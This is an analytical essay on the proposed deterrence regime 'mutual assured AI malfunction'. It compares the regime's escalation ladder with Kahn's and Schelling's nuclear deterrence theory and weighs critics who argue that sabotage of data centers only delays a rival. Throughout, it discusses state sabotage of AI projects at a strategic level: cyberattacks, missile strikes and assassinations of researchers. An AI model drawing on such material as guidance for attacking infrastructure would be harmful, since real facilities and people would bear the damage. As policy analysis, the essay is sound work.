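# Mutual assured AI malfunction: does its escalation ladder need the threat of general war?

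## Deterrence, escalation ladders and populations as hostages

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed condition in which any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and modeled it on nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper addresses the danger that one government will try to dominate the rest by being the first to get superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

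If a state threatens to wreck a rival's AI data centers, two things might stop the rival from ignoring the warning or retaliating afterward. The damage alone might be enough, since few governments will spend heavily on a project they expect to lose. Or the rival might fear escalation to general war, meaning unlimited war between major powers with a serious prospect of nuclear attacks on cities. In that case, the threat to the data centers would work only because millions of people who have nothing to do with AI are within reach of nuclear weapons. American strategists of the 1950s and 1960s developed most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these two explanations.

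### Denial, punishment and credibility

To deter people is to discourage them from an act by making them expect to regret it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of doing this, which he tried to combine into a single theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act itself, so that even success would not be worthwhile.

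"The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), uses crime as an everyday example. People could protect themselves with masonry walls, electric wire and armed guards, which in Snyder's terms is denial, but Schelling wrote that they mostly rely on hurting criminals afterward, or on the prospect of it. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* applies Snyder's distinction to the standard military case, NATO in the Cold War. Divisions in West Germany that could stop a Soviet advance deterred by denial. The American threat to answer an invasion with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union deterred by punishment, since carrying it out would not have protected German towns.

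An encyclopedia article, *Deterrence theory*, reduces the matter to an inequality. A threat deters when

(probability that the threatener acts × cost to the other side) > (probability that the forbidden act succeeds × benefit of success).

Punishment raises the damage a racing state expects, and denial lowers the gain it expects. In an invented example, a state values a decisive AI lead at 100 and believes it has an even chance of getting it by racing, so its expected gain is 50. A rival whose sabotage is certain to inflict damage of 20 does not deter it. If the same sabotage also cuts the chance of success to one in ten, the expected gain falls to 10, and damage of 20 is enough. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a war that would inflict damage of 10,000 amounts to expected damage of 100, which deters the state even when its expected gain is 50, without anyone sabotaging a data center.

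Deterrence is harder when a government thinks its survival depends on building superintelligence first, because it will value success so highly that modest damage will hardly affect its decision. To deter it, sabotage must either greatly reduce the chance of success or be backed by the threat of something much worse.

The first term on the left is credibility, the degree to which the threatened party believes that the other side can and will carry out the threat. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, took the national border as a rough dividing line. Nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France. Making the threat bigger does not solve this problem. He remarked in a footnote that American tanks on riot duty lacked credibility because they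 threatened too much, and that they were protected by a mildly electric bumper, a small threat that everyone believed.

The threats on MAIM's lower steps are easy to believe but may not hurt enough. Those on its upper steps are harder to believe, because carrying them out would also hurt the state that made them. Schelling did not think this problem always defeats a threat. Pedestrians stop trucks by walking in front of them, even though the pedestrian would come off worse in a collision. And no government can fully guarantee its own moderation in a crisis, so a threat can work by leaving something to chance, as Schelling put it elsewhere.

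### Kahn's ladder

In his 1965 book *On Escalation*, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out an escalation ladder, an ordered list of 44 hostile steps, or rungs, each more severe than the last. A review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) described the lowest rung as an "ostensible crisis" in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The highest is "spasm war," in which a nation fires everything it has to cause maximum destruction.

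Six thresholds divide the rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder into seven groups. Their names appear in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a hobbyists' page that reproduces Kahn's text. The first three groups, subcrisis maneuvering, traditional crises and intense crises, all stop short of nuclear use. In the fourth, which Kahn called bizarre crises, someone uses a nuclear weapon. The fifth consists of exemplary attacks on a great power's homeland, which Kahn called the central sanctuary. The sixth is all-out war against military targets. The belligerents target each other's civilians only in the seventh group, beyond what Kahn called the "no-city" threshold.

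Kahn's ladder puts attacks on cities at the top, but cities become part of the contest well before they are bombed. In the sixth group, the attacker at first spares most or all enemy cities, and Kahn suggested that it might be keeping them as hostages or pawns for later bargaining.

A threshold is useful because both sides can recognize it without having negotiated it. Schelling's example was the Korean War, in which both sides fought furiously but used no nuclear weapons, left Chinese territory alone and bombed no ships at sea. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) stresses that Kahn meant his ladder as an aid to studying how crises grow and subside, not as a rigid template. Leaders have decisions to make at each rung before escalating further, which gives them room to stop. A state that takes one step and visibly declines the next signals both how much it cares and how much it is still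 holding back.

Kahn's ladder is also a scheme for bargaining, and his critics disliked that part of it. Kahn held that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm will get a very bad bargain. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books called it a global game of chicken and asked why states should not reach agreements without threatening force. Kahn's argument is somewhat persuasive for adversaries who distrust each other, but it commits him to accepting real risks to get a better bargain.

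Kahn's most important claim for MAIM is that the middle and upper rungs of an escalation ladder, however remote they seem, affect what happens far below them. He was interested in low-level maneuvers only when they played on the fear of escalation. If that holds for AI, the effect of a cyberattack on a training run would depend partly on fear of what might follow. The MAIM ladder leaves room for this connection, since its last rung, which Hendrycks and colleagues call broader hostilities, includes a climb up existing military ladders.

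According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, escalation is likely to continue when a party faces an existential threat or is losing at the current level of conflict. A state would meet both conditions if it believed its rival was months from superintelligence and its own covert sabotage had just failed.

### Why strategists spoke of hostages

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other's society even after the other has struck first. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* describes "assured destruction" in the same way. The weapons that survive a first strike cannot undo it. Schelling wrote that a hundred million deaths are awesome as pure damage but useless in stopping a Soviet attack, especially if the plan is to inflict them afterward. MAD is therefore almost purely deterrence by punishment.

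Schelling wrote that hostages represent "the power to hurt in its purest form." He used the word both literally and figuratively. Caesar kept several hundred hostages from the unreliable tribes of Gaul so that he could threaten the tribes without mounting an expedition. For most of history, a ruler needed either such captives or a military victory before he could do anything decisive to an enemy's people. In the First World War, the German army could not reach French citizens until it had broken the Allied lines. Nuclear missiles now let opposing governments reach each other's populations without first defeating an army or taking captives.

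A hostage population is a group of civilians whose exposure to harm makes a threat against their government work. Not all civilians in danger are hostages in this sense. Schelling distinguished harm that is incidental to fighting, as when armies trample crops on the way to a battle, from harm that is the object. Bombing a munitions plant endangers the people who live beside it, but it would serve its purpose just as well if they had moved away. The residents of a city are hostages if an enemy threatens to bomb it to make them suffer, because the threat would lose its purpose if they left.

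Civilians can still be hostages in a war that spares them. In June 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that in a general war the United States would aim mainly at Soviet military forces, and said this would give the Soviet Union the strongest possible incentive to leave American cities alone. Schelling thought this sensible but denied that it was a return to conventional warfare. The plan would have relied on the threat to destroy Soviet cities, which the United States could make only while those cities were still standing. A campaign against data centers that killed nobody could likewise rely on a threat to kill civilians later.

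Schelling analyzed the arrangement dispassionately, but Fred Iklé, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Presidents Nixon and Ford, attacked it in "Can Nuclear Deterrence Last Out the Century?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1973). Michael Krepon reprinted the essay's main passages in Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011). Part of Iklé's case was practical. He thought strategists had cavalierly disregarded Winston Churchill's 1955 admission that deterrence did not cover lunatics, or dictators in the mood of Hitler in his last dugout. He also argued that no one could promise that an accident or an unauthorized launch would never happen.

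Iklé also objected on moral grounds. He complained that "assured destruction" leaves out what is to be destroyed, and that "assured genocide" would have been the honest phrase. He wrote that the method for preventing war rested on "the mass killing of hostages," which people had condemned since the Dark Ages. He proposed missile defenses, more accurate conventional weapons and an end to plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, so that leaders would have time to check before they fired. Krepon reports that arms controllers and abolitionists did not dispute his diagnosis but usually objected to the missile defenses.

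### The ABM Treaty

The two superpowers gave up nationwide missile defenses only months before Iklé's essay appeared. On May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty), which barred each country from building a defense of its whole territory, or even a base for one. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, at least 1,300 kilometers apart and with up to 100 interceptors each. A later protocol cut this to one site. Against arsenals of more than a thousand missiles, 100 interceptors could not protect a country. According to the official narrative published with the treaty, each side "leaves unchallenged" the ability of the other's retaliatory missiles to get through.

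The treaty limited missile defenses because a country with a good shield could strike first and then absorb the weakened retaliation. Its rival, seeing the shield go up, would build more missiles to overwhelm it, or in a crisis would be tempted to fire before losing the chance. The treaty's preamble presents limits on defense as a way to curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. In its own building, the United States had put defending its missiles ahead of defending its capital. In the letter that sent the treaty to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) reported that the country had begun work near missile bases in North Dakota and Montana but had not started on any site for Washington. Under the treaty, it would have to give up the Montana site.

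This exposure was a policy that a government could reverse. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on June 13, 2002.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a direct precedent. They want formal understandings that no state will fortify its largest data centers, so that every AI project stays open to attack. They also want states to put those data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. If both measures held, machines would be exposed to attack rather than people, as they were under the 1972 treaty. That difference lasts only as long as the threat to the machines is enough to deter states by itself.

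### What there is to attack, and why a rival might

A frontier data center is a building or campus full of the specialized processors that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a June 2026 report on a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, gives estimates for two of these sites. Project Rainier, the Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts, roughly three quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. Nobody can hide a site that draws this much power, or move it quickly. Racks of AI processors that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and older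 data centers must be rebuilt to house them.

Training is concentrated in a few data centers because a training run divides one calculation among many thousands of processors that must constantly exchange partial results. The exchange is fastest when the processors sit close together on dedicated links. Developers also have strong reasons to make the runs bigger. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. They concede that AI development may someday need less centralization, in which case a rival would have to find and disable many more data centers.

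*Superintelligence Strategy* begins its explanation of why a government would fear a rival's lead with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. In its example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured such a process, but a government could fear it without being sure it would happen.

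Several of the military fears concern MAD itself. Advanced AI might locate submerged missile submarines, pinpoint mobile launchers, or make missile defense work. Any of these could end one side's ability to retaliate while leaving the other's intact, so that only one population remained hostage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to consider preventive attacks before letting that happen. They add that a state that hurried its project and lost control of the resulting system would endanger everyone, including its enemies. Another state might therefore want to stop the project whether it expected the project to succeed or to go wrong.

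## The case that the ladder can stop short of war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways a government could stop a rival's AI project as a ladder with five rungs, from mildest to harshest: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, kinetic attack (physical force, such as missiles, bombs or drones) and broader hostilities. In their scheme, a state turns to a harsher rung when the milder ones have proved too weak. If governments behaved this way and the lower rungs usually worked, most disputes over AI projects would end there.

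### The five rungs

On the first rung, intelligence agencies quietly find out what a rival is building and how far it has got. Espionage damages nothing, so it is not a maiming attack, the authors' term for a hostile act meant to disable or degrade a rival's AI project. But a state that spies badly may attack too early, too late or in the wrong place.

Covert sabotage is the first rung that does harm. Insiders or hackers interfere with a project so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected, and the developers may blame bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. If secrecy limits a state too much, it can move to the third rung, an overt cyberattack. The victim's government can keep quiet about a fault it only suspects was sabotage,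 but a public outage puts it under pressure to respond.

The fourth rung is a missile or bomb attack on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if cyberattacks fail, some leaders may consider such strikes, arguing that it is more dangerous to let one actor risk dominating or destroying the world. In the same passage they call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary." This is the kind of threshold Schelling had in mind, because both sides can tell a computer failure from an explosion without having negotiated the difference. It is also a high threshold. Kahn placed exemplary attacks on a great power's homeland above the first use of a nuclear weapon. He was thinking chiefly of nuclear attacks, but even a conventional strike on a data center would mean bombing a great power's homeland, which neither superpower did to the other during the Cold War.

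The paper reserves the last rung for dire circumstances, when states may climb "existing escalation ladders" or threaten non-AI assets. Climbing an existing ladder means entering a military confrontation of the kind the powers already plan for, and between nuclear powers those plans extend to nuclear war. Threatening non-AI assets means putting something other than the project at risk, though the paper doesn't specify what. On the lower rungs, a state only spies on the AI project or attacks it, and the last rung removes that limit.

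Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM describes an additional vulnerability the superpowers share and does not displace MAD. Two governments that could wreck each other's data centers would still be able to destroy each other's cities. The authors nevertheless hold that MAIM "need not devolve into mutual assured human destruction." That is a claim about what is possible, and it depends on whether states would have good reasons to stay on the lower rungs of the ladder.

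### Why a state would carry out the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the fullest defense of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a response to critics who had compared MAIM with MAD and judged it inadequate. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which funds the magazine that published the essay, and Hendrycks edits the magazine.

Unlike retaliation under MAD, which comes too late to save anyone, a maiming attack comes before the harm it is meant to prevent. The state that threatens it has a selfish reason to carry it out, because the attack removes what that state fears, at least for a time. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, which in Snyder's terms is mostly denial, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

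An invented example shows how far the argument goes. A threatening state would lose 100 if its rival won a decisive AI lead, and it gives the rival an even chance, so its expected loss is 50. Covert sabotage that cuts the rival's chance to one in five reduces the expected loss to 20. The state therefore gains 30 by acting, and will act unless it expects to lose more than that from the rival's response. Suppose instead that a missile strike would end the project for good, a gain of 50, but carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of a war in which the state would lose 10,000. The expected loss from war is 100, so the strike is not worthwhile unless the chance of war is below one in two hundred.

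Threats of preemption on the lower rungs are therefore easy to believe, since the threatener would benefit from carrying them out and would risk little. On the fourth rung, the same reasoning can support or undermine a threat's credibility. The comparison with Iran does not settle the question, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

A threat must also be feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A racing state could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it needs for the race. Blocking the hardware supply could help avoid war because it would let a state slow a rival without firing on its territory.

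Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage in response is self-defense. They expect norms to shift toward this view, as they did for MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became orthodox. Whether a strike stays limited, however, depends less on the attacker's justification than on whether the targeted government accepts it, and a racing state that believes its own project is peaceful has no reason to do so.

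### Anonymity and signaling

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and the ability to tell who attacked that made MAD work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state trying to stop a project needs to know which project it is, and needs to identify an attacker only if it means to punish one. They add that developers who expect sabotage have a reason to hold back even if they could never prove who did it.

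Anonymity also helps keep a conflict small, because a government that cannot identify its attacker does not know whom to retaliate against. This is perhaps the best reason to think that a contest on the second rung would stay there.

But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use the early rungs to send a message. They imagine a rival determined to build superintelligence no matter what. Other states would respond with increasingly harsh interventions, which would show rising alarm and a willingness to go further. Delaney makes the same point with an example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage rather than jump straight to nuclear attacks on American energy infrastructure. The United States would learn from the early attacks where China's limits lay, and the two would have time to negotiate before an all-out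 war.

Covert sabotage is the rung of the ladder on which a state can best avoid retaliation, but it is also a poor way to explain what the state objects to. If an AI company decides that its failed training run was an engineering fault, its government learns nothing about China's limits. If the company finds the sabotage but cannot trace it, the government learns that somebody objects, but not who or to what. The threatening state could admit the attack in private, but it would then lose the protection of anonymity. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other's AI projects to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of something larger. An overt cyberattack fits that aim better than a covert one.

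Sabotage might still change a rival's behavior even if, as several critics suspect, it could only delay a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest aiming the threats at the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, to give a racing state an incentive to choose safer ones. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked. If it kept fortifying its sites and refusing to negotiate, other states would have ample proof of hostile intent and could "justifiably consider sober next steps." The essay does not specify these steps, but the milder interventions would already have failed by then.

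### Red lines and time

A red line is the act that triggers a threatened response. Several critics say that MAIM has none, because there is no single point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its computing capacity and training runs so gradually that China would never see a clear reason to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival began one on a large scale. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to law, where courts enforce standards as loose as "reasonable."

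The example of the generals shows that vague threats can work, but it fits poorly with the claim that MAIM can stop short of war, because the vague threat is nuclear. Delaney gives a better example. Nobody has published a rule on what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would shoot. The threatened response is local and limited to destroying the intruding aircraft. But NATO's nuclear weapons still back up that threat to some degree, and the case cannot show how Russia would behave without them.

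Climbing the ladder gradually also takes time. After each attack, the racing state has to notice it, work out what happened and decide whether to stop, while the threatening state has to watch for the result. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years by most projections, and that if waiting for a recursion proved too late, states could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines. Delaney also thinks months to years likely, but says an algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China.

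This disagreement matters more for the lower rungs than for the upper ones. A state that expected to have years could try sabotage, wait, and try again. If it thought it had three weeks, it would have little use for a method that might fail without its knowing, and would be tempted to start with whatever was most likely to work. Governments would also have had the least practice at talking to each other if progress were fast.

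### The danger of a race without rungs

Among MAIM's critics, Rehman and his colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence will attack a project that is nowhere near superintelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold points out that sudden advances could catch states unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but argue that they come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. As part of their normal work, intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI developers and military cyber commands already prepare attacks.

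On this view, governments without agreed rungs would make the same calculations with less information. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The proposal is meant to give such a country options short of war and to help other governments understand its actions.

The comparison supports a structured contest over an unstructured one, but it does not establish that the structured contest would end on a low rung, since a less likely war could still happen. Hendrycks and Khoja write that among rational states, "if cooperative measures are not implemented, escalation is unavoidable." They say that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, but they expect rivals who do not cooperate at all to end up closer to escalation than to a stable standoff. Their case for stopping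 short of war is therefore partly a case for the cooperative measures that accompany the threat.

The first measure Hendrycks and colleagues propose is for AI powers to tell each other what the ladder's rungs are, as nuclear rivals once mapped the steps that led to a launch. They also want data centers to be remote and unfortified. Inspections would help states distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data center that runs consumer services, and joint off-switches would give rivals a shared way to halt a project. Some of this depends on governments talking regularly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

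For those who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney lists a more surprising measure, which is for AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into their projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks. A state that can do that has less need of missiles. But weaker security also helps criminals and smaller states steal the models, and Hendrycks and colleagues list keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors among their main aims.

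### Where other ladders end

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives one such list, and Delaney gives another. He ranks six actions that China might take against American AI, in ascending order of severity: cyberattacks, unattributed physical sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would disable electronics across the continental United States. He leaves out espionage because he considers only actions that would slow development by at least six months. He thinks each action is much less likely than the milder ones, and expects China to take more severe actions only if it were more convinced of the danger.

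Delaney reconstructs the whole argument with three premises, the third of which is that the United States will back down "rather than risk WW3." He therefore treats fear of a wider war as part of the mechanism. He also gives reasons to doubt each premise. One reason to doubt the third is that Americans might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many final warnings that came to nothing. He replies that gradual escalation would show that this warning was serious.

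Jacob Stokes, a former member of the Obama administration's national security staff, works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), considers what a state could do if a rival were ahead in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform at human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which quotes the report, the state could try to sabotage its rival's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and the cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." Missiles and bombs are "the final option," and the most dangerous. Stokes also says that conventional munitions are enough to bomb a data center, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US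 to prepare extreme measures*.

| Ladder | Lowest step | Top step | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Espionage | Broader hostilities: threats to non-AI assets, or a climb up existing military ladders | Not listed, but existing ladders lead to it |
| Delaney | Cyberattacks on AI projects | High-altitude nuclear detonations | Listed as the top two steps |
| Stokes, as quoted by TechRadar | Sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack | Conventional bombing of data centers | Not listed |

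Stokes's list ends lowest, but that does not make bombing a safe place to stop. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, cites his view that states already half accept cyberattacks as normal conduct short of war, whereas bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. It also faults him for not considering how China would respond. Delaney likewise writes that governments are used to cyberattacks, but that strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside current norms. This agreement supports the case for the lower three rungs of the MAIM ladder, but the step to the fourth looks much larger than the earlier ones.

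The CNAS report's premises also give states less reason to climb the ladder. The report holds that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and sometimes could not. A government that believed this would have less to fear from coming second, and more time to react. The report recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. None of its nine recommendations would have the United States leave its own data centers open to attack, which MAIM requires for the deterrence to be mutual.

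The CNAS report drew hostile reactions. TechRadar called an attack on Chinese data centers effectively a declaration of war and asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American ones to protect itself. It also read the report as treating AGI as inevitable, though CNAS says the report only supposes a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether it will come. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." It noted that both countries are nuclear powers and said the implications of such strikes needed no elaboration.

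A newspaper commentary is limited evidence of China's war plans, and Beijing would have reason to sound alarmed whatever it intended. But Hendrycks and Khoja expected this kind of audience to become more accepting of sabotage as the stakes grew clear. A year after their essay, a prominent Chinese outlet was treating the fourth rung as a matter between nuclear powers, and did not separate an attack on machines from the war that might follow. A mainstream Washington think tank, however, now considers such attacks worth planning for, which suggests that American norms, at least, may be changing.

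### Threats to things other than AI

Hendrycks and colleagues put threats to non-AI assets at the top of their ladder, for dire circumstances, but they also describe a much earlier use for them. If a state tried to protect its project by burying the data center, they argue, construction would be slow and enormously expensive, rivals could sabotage it along the way, and rivals could threaten non-AI assets to deter the project before it begins. Rivals could therefore start with the most severe step on the ladder, before there is any data center to attack.

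Threats of this kind are punishment in Snyder's sense. Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument, that a maiming attack is worth carrying out because it removes the danger, does not apply to them. An attack on a port or a naval base would leave the AI project intact, and the attacker would gain only if the pain, or the fear of more, made the other government give in. The racing state would have the old reason to doubt the threat, since carrying it out would hurt the attacker badly without directly stopping the project.

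Much depends on which assets are meant. Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars as pressure states might apply outside AI. Sanctions are well short of war, and threatening them early would easily fit the claim that the last rung is avoidable. But they would probably not deter a government that believed superintelligence would decide its survival. To deter that government before it started building, a threat would have to endanger something it valued about as much. Threats of that size belong to the other half of the same rung, the climb up existing military ladders.

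## The case that sabotage only delays a rival and so needs a larger threat

A racing state that expects sabotage to delay it by six months may plan for the delay and keep going. A rival that still wants to stop it then has to threaten something worse. David Abecassis made this case in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agrees with the proposal's premise that states will not sit idle while a rival builds superintelligence, but he argues that sabotage is too weak a threat to stop a government that badly wants to win.

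### Seven conditions

Drawing on *Understanding Deterrence*, by the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The racing state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can tell when that happens.
3. The threatening state can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The racing state believes its rival is able to carry out the threat.
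5. The racing state believes its rival is willing to, despite the costs to itself.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the racing state stands to gain.
7. The racing state takes costs and benefits into account at all.

He illustrates this with American policy on Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about what it would do, but a large-scale invasion is an obvious red line. The threat of possible military intervention and severe economic damage is meant to convince Beijing that it would lose more by invading than the island is worth to it.

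MAIM has trouble meeting the first three conditions. Abecassis thinks the suggested red line, fully automated AI research, is about as late as anyone could draw it. The gap in ability between an accepted use, such as AI that writes software unaided, and a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be very small. Drawing the line earlier is hard because AI abilities advance together. A company that builds a better AI programmer also gets a better AI researcher, even if that wasn't its aim. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, its abilities can keep growing after training ends, and a foreign government has to judge all this through spies.

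Spies might miss the signs that a rival is about to pull ahead, or mistake normal activity for a threat and set off needless sabotage, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Abecassis would move the red lines much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the buildup of computing power. His other four conditions concern whether a state that saw a red line crossed could do enough about it.

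### Sabotage as denial

Abecassis classifies the threat to sabotage a project as deterrence by denial, because the threat works by making the project fail. How well it deters then depends on how likely the project is to fail.

He doubts that any type of attack makes failure likely enough. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before the run ended and return to an earlier saved version. Attacks that damage equipment have an uneven record, and he estimates that Stuxnet affected about 11 percent of Iran's vulnerable centrifuges. AI processors are spread across many sites, vary in make and belong to different operators, who could contain an attack once someone noticed it. Missiles would also have difficulty reaching enough of the hardware, and because everyone would see them land, a rival might doubt that anyone would fire them.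 He accepts that climbing the escalation ladder gradually could reduce that doubt.

These are judgments, and other researchers are less certain. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage if AI progress continues to depend on them. The paper lists as unresolved whether states could sabotage a project repeatedly, whether governments would develop the means in time, and whether leaders would use them. It also notes that states have typically used sabotage in wartime, which makes its use between two powers at peace harder to predict.

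Abecassis offers evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies through an imagined crisis. In *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. Somebody also had to decide how much damage each attack did, so the results partly reflect what the organizers already believed. The exercises are probably better evidence of how people would act than of how much damage sabotage would do. Players were quick to sabotage each other, and the contest settled into a stable pattern. That supports the idea that the lower rungs of the ladder can stay limited, but it also suggests that they do not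 stop a rival's project.

### When the prize seems total

The proposal describes the stakes as total, with permanent dominance on one side and subjugation or destruction on the other. Abecassis doubts that a state that believes this would give up over a delay. Slowing a project might be enough if the racing state wanted it only moderately.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show why the size of the prize matters so much. It describes a state in a nuclear standoff that is considering a first strike. The strike costs I to launch. With probability π it destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins something worth V, and otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage D. The state breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

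V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

More destructive retaliation raises this threshold. So does an arsenal that is hard to destroy, because it makes π small. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence, the loser is left with almost nothing and cannot retaliate. Unlike in the Cold War, waiting does not keep a state safe. MAIM can be understood as an attempt to impose a penalty before anyone has won.

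The same formula can describe a state deciding whether to race. Suppose that racing costs 10, that failure brings a further loss of 20, and that the state has an even chance of success. It will race for any prize worth more than 40. If sabotage cuts its chance to one in ten, the threshold rises to 280, but a government that valued a decisive lead at 500 would still race. If instead the chance of success stays at one half and failure brings a loss of 1,000, as a wider war might, the threshold is 1,020 and the same government stays out. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. As the prize grows, sabotage has to come closer to guaranteeing failure in order to deter, whereas a threatened punishment can be made larger.

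Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They wrote that halting an AI program would carry "essentially the same costs" as being the victim of a maiming attack, because the state loses the program in both cases. On these terms, even a government that fully believes the threat has no reason to stop, because stopping gives up the program for certain, while continuing loses it only if the sabotage works.

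The argument is strong if the two losses are equal, but they often wouldn't be. A government that stops keeps its unspent money and can put its processors to other uses. After an attack, it might have neither. MAIM's threats also concern only bids for dominance, so a government could comply and keep a large commercial AI industry. Compliance is preferable partly because the government could keep that industry and partly because an attack would do damage beyond ending the forbidden project. By Snyder's definition, that additional damage is punishment, even when it falls only on machines.

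Abecassis goes further and argues that if sabotage can only delay a rival, the threat must rely on attacks on non-AI assets or on general hostilities. MAIM would then have moved from denial to punishment. He notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate. On his account, the ladder's lower rungs supply only threats that are fairly safe but too weak to deter a rival, and threats strong enough to do so would be less safe.

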